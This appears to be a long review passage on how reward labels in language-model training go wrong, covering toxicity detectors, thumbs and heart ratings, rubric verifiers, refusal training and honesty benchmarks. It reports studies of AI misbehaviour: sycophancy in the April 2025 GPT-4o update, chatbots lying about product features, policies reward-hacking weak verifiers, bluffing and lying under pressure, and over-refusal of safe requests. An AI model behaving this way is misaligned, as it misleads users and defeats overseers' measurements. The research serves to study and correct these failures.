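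A separate measure of the outcome helps only if it measures the right thing. Hu and colleagues evaluated the trained policies with a detector that was not used in training. Alexandra Institute's *Danish ELECTRA for hate speech (offensive language) detection*, the detector's model card, describes it as a classifier of offensive Danish text, trained on Danish social media. The prompts were in English. The fall in toxicity is probably real, since the detector may respond to English swear words and the results also held under three other toxicity judges. But a low score from a Danish detector is little evidence about English text, and toxicity scores don't measure whether the policy still writes about Muslims or continues a sentence in AAE.

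### The missing coverage test

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2021 coverage tests on a policy trained with a toxicity reward. In *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) still list the suppression of dialect and identity-related language as an open problem, and the studies they cite for it date from 2021. They call for benchmarks that measure what detoxification preserves as well as what it removes.

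*Aligning to What?* (2025) examined how training on human feedback affects a model's covert attitudes toward speakers of African American English (AAE) and of standard American English. It concluded that such training is inadequate for reducing bias, and found that fine-tuning on examples beforehand made the biases more resistant to change. These findings don't establish how well a model writes AAE, since a model could be biased against AAE speakers and still write the dialect well, or show little bias and write it poorly.

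*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) counted grammatical features of African American English in text from Gemma, Llama and GPT-4o and compared them with human usage. One feature was the habitual "be", as in "she be working", which means that she works regularly. It appeared about 44 times per 10,000 sentences in tweets by people, compared with 4 in Llama's text and 88 in GPT-4o's. The models also used double negatives less than people did. Llama's underuse and GPT-4o's overuse of the habitual "be" don't suggest a single cause, and because the study compares finished models, it can't show what any stage of training contributed.

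Another audit, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), uses a better test than plain perplexity. It splits matched texts into a beginning and an ending, then measures the perplexity of each ending after each beginning, in all four combinations of dialect. A model that treats the dialects alike should assign lower perplexity to the AAE ending after an AAE beginning, and to the standard ending after a standard beginning. Because the test compares two endings to the same text, a general rise in perplexity is less likely to be mistaken for a loss of dialect.

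To determine what a toxicity reward does, researchers would have to run a test like this on a policy before and after training, and on a second policy trained the same way but without the toxicity reward. Without the second policy, they could not separate the effect of the reward from the effect of learning to answer like an assistant, which by itself moves a model away from the language of tweets. The bound on loss is a reason to measure not only perplexity but also how often the policy names each group when the prompt invites it, and how often it uses features of AAE when the prompt does. The test looks feasible because GPT-Neo is small, the detoxification recipe is public, and the 2026 experiments already covered the most resource-intensive part.

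## Helpfulness ratings, length, flattery and refusal

Helpfulness is harder to define than toxicity. Even when raters have settled preferences, a "helpful" label can record four different things: the rater's immediate approval, the user's later benefit, how well the reply follows instructions, or how polished it looks. Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot for an 8K television and gets a friendly, tidy answer recommending one that is not 8K. She approves of the reply, which addresses her question and looks polished, but she discovers when the television arrives that the reply did not benefit her.

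In most existing text, a good answer usually also pleases people, does what they asked and is well presented. Training can separate these qualities, because a policy can raise its reward by improving whichever one is easiest to change.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people a week were using. The rollout finished on 25 April. The new version flattered people, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On 27 April, staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

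The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward is 0.3 points lower for a flattering reply, and each of three changes adds back 0.12. The starting model flatters in 10% of its replies, and β is 0.1.

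| Changes included | Net reward for flattery | Flattering replies at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | 0.6% |
| One | −0.18 | 1.8% |
| Two | −0.06 | 5.7% |
| All three | +0.06 | 17% |

Each change alone makes the policy much less flattering than the model it started from. The policy becomes more flattering than that model only when all the changes are combined.

The combined model generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests before launch, and the small group of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers who talked with it said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, discourages it.

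OpenAI launched the update despite its testers' unease because the numbers were favourable and users had responded well. It later described this as the wrong decision. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. After the rollback, it began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour or personality problems, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good, and planned an optional early testing phase for users.

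### The evidence that was missing

The A/B test's measures included thumbs ratings, which were also the source of the new reward signal, so the test provided less independent confirmation than it appeared to. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the reward and the test shared a method. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, learning to flatter will improve a policy's results in such a test. The test's other measures, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, also recorded how people reacted at the time.

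OpenAI lacked discriminant evidence, which would have shown whether the reward distinguished helpful replies from merely agreeable ones. It would have had some if it had scored pairs of replies to mistaken users, with one reply agreeing and the other correcting the mistake. OpenAI also lacked evidence about whether people were better off later. The expert testers, who had noticed that something seemed off, were the only source of evidence with different weaknesses from the reward.

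The two accounts don't show how much the thumbs signal contributed. OpenAI published no figures and described no version trained without the signal, and it says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI saw it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) tested models with two weeks of context from 38 real users. Memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in overly affirmative replies, such as 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A test that starts every conversation without earlier context may therefore underestimate sycophancy.

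### Approval without benefit

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured approval and benefit separately. They trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers, who could buy one of three products or nothing. A larger language model played the shoppers and rated the conversations. The chatbot could see every product's features, but shoppers had to ask about them. Shoppers got a utility of 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if their purchase lacked a feature they needed. If the purchase met the need, utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

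When training used ratings given at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while utility fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Liang and colleagues trained another chatbot on ratings that the simulated shopper gave after learning how the purchase turned out. They then ran a study with 200 people, half of whom used each chatbot.

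| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An ordinary A/B test would have measured only the first row. With about 100 people per chatbot, the standard error of the difference is roughly 0.14, so the gap of 0.05 is indistinguishable from zero. The harm would probably be a different size in real shopping, since these shoppers had no other source of information about the products.

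Following a user's instructions doesn't guarantee that the user benefits either. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In one common pattern, people asked for complete messages to send to partners or relatives, and Claude wrote them. Among the more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average.

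Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't fit their values, and users often expressed regret in these conversations. Ratings stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, probably because they hadn't realized it; a rating can only reflect harm that the rater has already noticed.

These ratings are weaker evidence than an experiment because people chose whether to rate, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody rated an alternative reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested best-of-n selection, using a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts. The rate of disempowering replies changed little, so the preference model didn't show the apparent bias of the raw ratings, but it didn't correct the behaviour either.

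### Training on heart reactions

Meta has published the results of training the same model with different weights on a user-feedback reward, which OpenAI did not. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart. About one message in a thousand does. They had good evidence for using this measure. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the following week, and across ten versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score correlated 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave.

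None of those ten versions had been trained directly on the score. Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a policy, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety the same and varying the weight on hearts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

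The classifier had correctly predicted that hearts would increase, so it remained a good measure of hearts under optimization, but it failed as a measure of helpfulness. The correlation of 0.95 could not have revealed this failure because it compared the score only with hearts.

People tend to leave a heart when a conversation ends, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The policy therefore learned to end conversations. It answered one greeting by saying it had been nice to chat, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. A goodbye often follows a satisfying conversation but isn't what makes it satisfying. The 28% increase in hearts amounts to about three more per 10,000 messages.

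### Rewards for agreeing with the user

Paid raters can favour agreement too. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, cite an analysis of preference data in which people tended to choose replies that matched the user's stated beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. To test whether public reward models had learned this preference, they added a mistaken belief to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it.

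On 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies earned more reward on average. Best-of-n selection made the chosen replies more sycophantic on these prompts as n grew, and less sycophantic on the rest. An audit that averaged over all the prompts could therefore report that the reward favours correction, while training would still teach the policy to endorse mistakes on about a third of them. (The replies came from models that had instructions to agree or to correct, so they may differ from what a policy would write unprompted.)

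Shapira and colleagues also worked out when a reward makes sycophancy worse. If a share p of the starting model's replies agree with the user's mistake, and agreeing replies earn Δ more on average than correcting ones, then under light optimization the share changes by about

p(1 − p)·Δ/β

with β weighting the KL penalty as before. When the starting model always corrects the mistake, p is zero and there is nothing for the reward to amplify. The effect is largest when the model is undecided.

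Stronger optimization can favor the kind of reply with the lower average reward. Suppose half of the starting model's replies agree with a user's mistake, and the other half correct it and earn 1 point each. Of the agreeing replies, 98% earn nothing and 2% are charming enough to earn 3, for an average of 0.06. A smaller β means stronger optimization. At β = 1, the optimum cuts the share of agreeing replies from 50% to 34%, but at β = 0.5 it raises the share to 55%, and at β = 0.25 to 98%. A developer who compared only average rewards would have approved this reward, so an audit should also compare the highest-scoring replies of each kind.

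Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because that person may hold the mistaken belief. Thumbs ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt, so if the conjecture is right, they are an especially poor source of labels for training a model to correct users.

### Length and polish

Length was the first widely recognized proxy for quality in learned rewards. In *A Long Way to Go* (2024), Singhal and colleagues found that rewarding length alone could reproduce most of the improvement from preference training. Lamparth and colleagues, citing this work, note that annotators choose longer replies disproportionately often, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality.

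Some newer reward models are biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). An older model did no better than chance when the two answers were of similar length, but usually preferred the padded correct answer to the wrong one. Several newer models picked the correct answer less often when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected.

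A mild preference for length remains elsewhere. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model scored five candidate replies to each of 5,000 prompts. The longest reply won 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance, and length correlated 0.31 with the score. The paper reasonably concludes that length is not the dominant factor, since a correlation of 0.31 accounts for about 10% of the variance. But some prompts need a long answer, so these figures can't show whether the reward model favours length itself or better answers. The mathematics test is more informative because padding doesn't change whether an answer is correct.

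Removing the preference for length leaves the preference for polish in place. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also lists exclamation marks and bold text among the features that reward models can favour. Han and colleagues made sure that their heart classifier depended little on length. The length of replies changed by only 2% even at the highest weight, but the replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks.

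### Refusing safe requests

Training on a harmlessness label can make a policy too reluctant to do what people ask. If raters compare replies mostly to dangerous requests, they will usually prefer refusals. A reward model can then fit their choices by favouring refusals whenever alarming words appear, even in a harmless question such as "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program.

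Suppose that answering the Python question earns 0.5 points for helpfulness but loses 1 point for harmlessness because the answer repeats the word "kill", and that a refusal scores 0. If the starting model refuses such questions 2% of the time, the optimal model refuses them 13% of the time at β = 0.25 and 75% at β = 0.1.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built *OR-Bench* to measure this problem. It has 80,000 safe prompts that sound harmful, including about 1,000 that strong models tend to refuse, plus a separate set of 600 harmful prompts. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts generally refused more of the safe ones too, with a rank correlation of almost 0.9. A developer who tested only on harmful prompts would therefore tend to pick a model that also refuses many safe requests. Language models wrote the prompts and judged which were safe, so some of those judgments are debatable.

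User ratings have the opposite bias, toward compliance. Han and colleagues found that their heart classifier sometimes penalized valid refusals, since people rarely give a heart to a reply that turns them down. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward, but safety scores still fell when they added the reward for hearts. Combining a label that favours refusal with one that favours compliance doesn't cancel the errors, because they may affect different prompts. The policy can still refuse the Python question and answer a dangerous one that contains no alarming words.

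Whether a refusal is correct also depends on the application. Gehrmann points out that a reward model must score refusals by the policies of the organization using it, which makes the model harder to transfer to another organization. A hospital and a children's tutoring service should refuse different questions, so a harmlessness model borrowed from elsewhere needs new refusal labels even if it detects insults well.

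### Replacing the rating with a list of criteria

One response to an ambiguous rating is to replace it with a rubric, a list of explicit criteria for each prompt. A language model called the verifier checks which criteria a reply meets. If criterion k has weight w_k, and g_k is 1 when the verifier judges it met and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = Σ w_k·g_k / Σ w_k

(This form assumes that every weight is positive.) A rubric makes the developer state what helpfulness includes and lets them trace a low score to particular criteria. But the reward can still go wrong if the verifier misapplies a criterion or the rubric omits part of helpfulness.

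Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the two separately. They trained their main policy, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and scientific questions, using a verifier's score as the proxy reward. In some runs the verifier was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with stronger judges on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. In others it was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92% of both. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same replies to produce a reference reward, used only in evaluation. Any gap between the two rewards therefore came from the verifier.

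With the weak verifier, the proxy reward rose sharply, while the reference reward improved much less and levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the policy had gained credit since the previous check. At first, all three judges rejected 39% of these credits in medicine and 63% in science. By the end, they rejected 65% and 75%. The strong verifier also gave credit wrongly, but the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't climb.

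The verifiers made three kinds of mistakes, in similar proportions. They accepted replies that met only part of a multi-part criterion, counted content the reply hadn't stated, or accepted a related topic in place of a precise claim. A policy can exploit all three by mentioning more things less precisely.

The proxy reward was still at or near its highest point at the end of every run, so it could not be used to decide when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a usable signal in the policy's own probabilities. They generated replies from the policy with the rubric provided, then measured how much less probable those replies were under the same policy without the rubric. In all four main runs, this gap reached its minimum within 100 training steps of the peak in reference reward. Measuring it required no outside judge.

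### When the verifier is right and the rubric is incomplete

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for omissions by comparing the policy from the strong-verifier medical run with its starting model. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when judging overall quality without them. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

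The makeup of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that reward a reply for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to criteria that check for errors or unwanted content. Training raised the share of the first kind that replies met from 28% to 43%, while the share of the second kind fell from 52% to 50%. Replies also became longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

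Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of ten facts and one point for making no false claims. Even with a perfect verifier, a short reply with four of the facts and no false claims would score 5/11, or 0.45, while a long one with eight facts and three false claims would score 8/11, or 0.73.

An outside benchmark can have the same omission. HealthBench is a set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians, and about three quarters of its weight also goes to content that should be present. The policy trained with the strong verifier kept improving on HealthBench until the end of training, so a developer who used it as the independent check would have seen only improvement.

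Language models gave the rubric-free verdict, so people might judge the replies differently. Still, Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that such judges tend to favour long answers, which makes the judges' preference for the shorter replies more convincing. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once and didn't try changing the weights, so the explanation based on missing penalties remains a plausible inference.

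Rubrics that list errors have done better on technical problems. In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026) collected a model's wrong solutions and had a language model extract a list of about 250 mistakes for each field. A judge then marked a new solution as incorrect if it contained any mistake on the list, so extra content could not make up for a serious error. Training on these judgments raised accuracy by up to 45% over training on a general judge's, and came close to the results of training on known answers while using as few as a fifth of those answers.

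This method requires known answers to identify the wrong solutions. To apply it to advice about a career or a quarrel, a developer would need a record of which advice had turned out badly, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating given at the end of the conversation doesn't provide one.

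## Honesty labels and the properties they confuse

The shopping chatbot claimed that products had features they lacked even though it could see the correct list, so its claims were dishonest as well as false. A chatbot with an outdated catalogue might have made the same claims honestly. A rater who saw only the two conversations could not tell which chatbot was dishonest.

A label called "honesty" can record any of four properties, and each one calls for different evidence.

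| Property | When it holds | What a label would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The statement is true | The statement and the facts |
| Honesty | The statement matches what the model represents as true | The statement and separate evidence of what the model represents, such as its answers to neutral questions |
| Calibration | Stated confidence matches the rate of being right | Many statements with their stated confidence, and the facts for each |
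| Appearance of candour | The reply sounds frank, for example because it admits doubt | Only the reply |

A model can make an accurate statement by luck while representing it as false. A model that claims to be 70% sure of every answer, and gets 70% of them right, is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. Agreeing with a user's mistaken claim is dishonest only if the model represents the claim as mistaken.

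A rater who sees only the reply can judge only how candid it sounds. A reward model trained on such ratings will probably learn to score how candid a reply sounds, and a policy can sound candid by using a few phrases.

### Comparing statements with beliefs

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure accuracy and honesty separately in *The MASK Benchmark*. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. They first ask the model about it three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. Consistent answers count as the model's belief. A "pressure prompt" then puts the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some other goal. A language model extracts the position in each reply, and a program compares the positions. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the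 model's belief, and a belief as inaccurate if it contradicts the facts.

Of ten prominent models, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63% of examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least, in 27%. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. A developer who used accuracy to measure honesty would therefore have tended to prefer the models that lied more.

The benchmark covers only part of honesty. It excludes deception by omission, and it relies on how each scenario is written to establish intent to deceive, without checking for that intent. On 150 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, the automated pipeline's labels matched theirs 86.4% of the time.

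The main score is also a poor candidate for a reward. It is the share of examples in which the model doesn't lie, so it counts evasive replies and inconsistent answers to neutral questions as successes. A model that told the truth in 70% of examples and lied in the rest would score 70, as would one that told the truth in 40%, evaded in 30% and lied in 30%. A model that always evaded would score 100. A policy trained on this score could raise it by becoming vague under pressure, or by answering neutral questions so erratically that it had no belief to contradict. On Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, evasions and missing beliefs together make up about 25–35% of responses.

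### Newer MASK results

In October 2026, honesty scores on the leaderboard ranged from about 96 to 42. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95 when it reasoned before answering, and a March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 scored 45. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72 without extended reasoning and 82 with it, so the score depends on both the model and how a developer runs it.

*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of an independent replication, describes full runs on seven newer models. Accuracy still rose with training compute. Most of the new models also fit the negative correlation between compute and honesty found in 2025, but two were much more honest than their compute would predict and were also among the most accurate. The correlation therefore does not hold for all large models.

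Honesty also does not improve steadily from one release to the next. In April 2026, Anthropic reported MASK honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to the digest *Honesty & Hallucinations*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published that September, describes the model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) called for claims the model knew were false, the model complied more often if it judged the harm to be low.

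Whether a model is dishonest when it follows instructions to say something false depends on the definition of dishonesty. A company may want its chatbot to play a character, and a user who knows this is not deceived. Someone who writes an honesty label needs to decide whether a false statement made on a third party's instructions counts as dishonest, and whether the answer changes when the user is likely to believe the statement.

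### When guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of the paper's authors and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. By MASK's rules the model had no belief about the date, so none of these answers was a lie. They were bluffs, meaning guesses stated as fact.

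Rewarding accuracy can teach a policy to bluff. Suppose that a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs c, and "I don't know" earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, a guess earns p − c(1 − p) on average. This is more than 0 whenever

p > c/(1 + c)

When c = 0, guessing is worthwhile if there is any chance of being right, but when c = 1, it is worthwhile only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

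Suppose a policy's guesses on a set of questions are right 30% of the time, and it can't tell which ones are right. Before training, it guesses on half of the questions and abstains on the rest, so it gets 15% right and 35% wrong. With c = 0, a guess earns 0.3 more on average than abstaining. At β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of guessing by exp(3), or about 20, so the trained policy guesses on 95% of the questions and gets 29% right and 67% wrong. Its score on an accuracy benchmark would nearly double, although it has learned no new facts. With c = 1, a guess loses 0.4 on average, and the trained policy abstains on 98% of the questions.

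Kalai and colleagues prove that when a grader scores every response 1 or 0 and gives 0 for abstaining, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric, and they think it may still score an admission of ignorance below a passable answer that contains invented facts. They argue that adding a special test for hallucinations would not help much while developers compete on all the other benchmarks.

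They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and penalising a wrong answer by t/(1 − t), which is the rule above solved for c. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The September 2025 version of the paper gives 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but that is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.) They want the threshold in the question because, if it stays hidden, different penalties favour different models and developers are unlikely to agree on one.

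They support their claim that grading sustains bluffing with this argument and the survey of benchmarks, not with a training experiment. They also show that errors begin earlier. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They also reproduce an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its success rate before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterwards. Those were probabilities inside the model, not confidence stated to a user. A reward for accuracy is also only one possible cause of overconfidence, since a penalty on length can produce it too.

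Claude Mythos 5.1 illustrates a change in guessing. According to Anthropic, it abstained less often than Claude Mythos 5 on factual questions and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Counting only right answers would have shown an improvement, but its net accuracy score was slightly lower, by an amount within the margin of error.

A penalty for wrong answers is better than none, but the grader still can't tell whether "I don't know" is true. If the penalty is high enough, a policy can get more reward by saying "I don't know" to questions it could have answered correctly.

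### A reward for claims that nobody can check

In the guessing problem, the safe option is to admit ignorance. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied the reverse case, in which the safe option is to bluff. A model reviews a Python function and answers either BUGGY, with an input on which the function fails, or CORRECT. A test can confirm that the input causes a failure, but no test can fully confirm that a function is correct. If training rewards CORRECT whenever the tests find nothing, then whenever the tests miss a bug, the model can earn the reward by calling the function correct.

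Most of the experiments used a logic task that let the researchers control every detail. Each problem gives some facts, some rules and a goal. For example, the facts are p1 and p2, one rule derives p3 from p1 and p2, another derives p4 from p3, and the goal is p4. The right answer is DERIVABLE, with a proof. If the second rule needs p6 instead of p3, the goal can't be reached, and the right answer is UNDERIVABLE, with a list of everything that does follow from the facts. A program checks the proof or the list.

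The reward is 1 for DERIVABLE with a valid proof and a smaller amount b for DERIVABLE without one. For UNDERIVABLE, it is r if the checker accepts the list and 0 otherwise. On an underivable problem, the bluff therefore always receives b, while an honest attempt receives r with probability p, the model's rate of producing valid lists.

The training algorithm, GRPO, samples eight answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In any group that contains both kinds of answer, it will on average reinforce the honest attempts if pr is greater than b, and the bluffs if b is greater. The basic prediction is therefore that honesty survives when

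pr/b > 1

One of the starting models had p = 0.77. With r = 1, a reward of 0.70 for an unproved claim gives a ratio of 1.1, which favours honesty, and a reward of 0.81 gives 0.95, which favours bluffing.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction in seven conditions, which covered the logic task at two levels of difficulty, two models that reviewed code, and a model that could abstain on school mathematics. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they defined as honest verdicts on at most 20% of the relevant problems. Most runs with a ratio below 1 collapsed, but some recovered.

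### Why a checker beats a lottery

To explain the recoveries, the researchers ran a control that rewarded honest attempts at random. Each honest attempt received a reward of r with a fixed probability equal to the starting model's success rate, whether or not the attempt was valid. At the start of training, the average reward was therefore the same as with the checker.

| Task and ratio pr/b | With the checker | With the lottery |
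|---|---|---|
| Easier logic task, 1.07 | Both runs stayed honest | The one run stayed honest |
| Easier logic task, 0.95 | All four runs fell, then recovered to 68–85% honest | All four runs collapsed |
| Harder logic task, 0.92 | Three runs ended at 20–47% honest | Three runs ended at 0–0.2% honest |

The difference cannot come from the initial size of the reward. The checker rewarded only valid attempts, so the attempts improved. In the runs at 0.95, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the true ratio to about 1.07. The lottery rewarded good and bad attempts alike, so it gave no reason to improve. The race in the title is between attempts improving and bluffs displacing them. A rater who rewards an admitted fault without checking whether it is real resembles the lottery more than the checker.

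Two complications matter to anyone who sets such a reward. DERIVABLE is the right answer to half the problems, and learning to give it there also pushes the policy toward giving it where it is wrong. Bottman and Oblomkov write this extra push as κ, and the condition for a training step to increase honesty becomes

p̃r/b > 1 + κ

where p̃ is the success rate on underivable problems, weighted toward those on which the model still gives both verdicts. The push starts large and fades as the policy settles on the derivable problems. Runs just above the basic threshold therefore became less honest before they became more so. On the logic task the dip was small, from 99% to between 84% and 94%, but on code honesty fell almost to zero. A developer who stopped there would have a bluffing policy from a reward that would eventually have favoured honesty.

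Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily also makes a policy give it where it is false. At a ratio of 3, the two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74% before training, though they identified about 90% of the buggy ones. The study's main honesty measure counts only verdicts on buggy programs, so a model that called every program buggy would score 100%. Bottman and Oblomkov point this out and report results on correct programs separately.

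The mathematics condition tests the penalty for wrong answers directly. The model's answers were right 70% of the time, so by the guessing rule it should start to prefer "I don't know" at a penalty of about 2.3. One run with a penalty of about 3 kept answering. Two runs with a penalty of about 9 almost completely stopped answering, although the model could have solved most of the problems. Such a policy would look humble, although most of its claims of ignorance would be false.

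### Did the collapsed models still represent the truth?

A policy that always answers DERIVABLE might have lost the ability to distinguish derivable problems from non-derivable ones, which would make it inaccurate rather than dishonest. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a linear probe on the starting model's internal activations and applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models. The probe correctly ranked random pairs of one derivable and one non-derivable problem 92–99% of the time.

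That is good evidence against forgetting but weaker evidence of belief, because information can be present in a model without affecting what the model does, as with the probes of reward models described earlier. The probe's scores had also moved, so that with its original cut-off it classed 55–98% of the underivable problems as derivable, just as the collapsed models did. MASK's method would probably have missed the problem, because these models gave the false verdict without any pressure, and their neutral answers would have matched it. Training a policy on a lie detector's verdicts can make it honest, or dishonest in ways the detector misses.

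The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 steps, and most of the thresholds are based on one run at each end. The experiments are stronger evidence for the direction of the effect and the value of a checker than for any particular ratio. They also depend on having something to check, which is missing when a model gives advice about a quarrel.

### A political lean from truthfulness data

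Training a reward model on plain facts removes the need to judge sincerity, but the model can still favor one political side. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They trained three sizes of the open model Pythia on each of four datasets, which covered facts from Wikipedia, school science, questions that invite common misconceptions, and simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. They then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and the gap usually grew with model size.

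Political content in the training data was an obvious possible cause of the lean. Fulay and colleagues searched for it with keywords and checked the matches by hand. About 2% of the misconceptions dataset was political, and less than 1% of each of the others. For example, 35 of the science questions were about climate change. They also had GPT-3.5 read 1,000 examples from each dataset, and this second search found little. Before training the 12 models, they removed the political content they had found, so the lean appeared without it.

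Style could also lead a reward model to penalize right-leaning statements, for example if they and false statements both contained more negations. A simple model that uses only sequences of up to three words would learn the same pattern. On the facts written by language models, this simple model showed a lean similar to that of the larger models, so style may explain that case. On the other three datasets, its results were not clearly related to theirs.

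The lean could be construct-irrelevant variance, or the left-leaning statements in the pairs could make more true claims. In the second case, a valid truth score should rate those statements higher, and removing the lean would make the score worse. The lean should also be strongest on topics where the parties dispute matters of fact. The regression that Fulay and colleagues ran on the 12 models gives this explanation little support. Right-leaning statements scored about 0.07 lower than left-leaning ones on climate change, but 0.23 lower on labour unions, where more of the dispute is about values. They scored 0.15 higher on the death penalty and 0.03 higher on taxation.

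Any systematic preference among statements that recommend a policy is irrelevant variance, because a recommendation is neither true nor false. The study can't show whether a preference among statements of fact is also irrelevant variance, since nobody labelled the political statements as true or false. GPT-3.5 wrote them and may have worded one side's more carefully. A better test would use true and false claims associated with each side and compare the scores of equally true ones. Any remaining gap would be an error in the score.

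The left lean could come from the base model, as the preference between "love" and "freedom" described earlier did, because Pythia was trained on a great deal of political text before any of the four datasets. Fulay and colleagues leave the cause open. If the gap on labour unions carried over to two replies to the same prompt, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the left-leaning reply by about ten, even though the gaps look small.

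### Honest behaviour that depends on the grader

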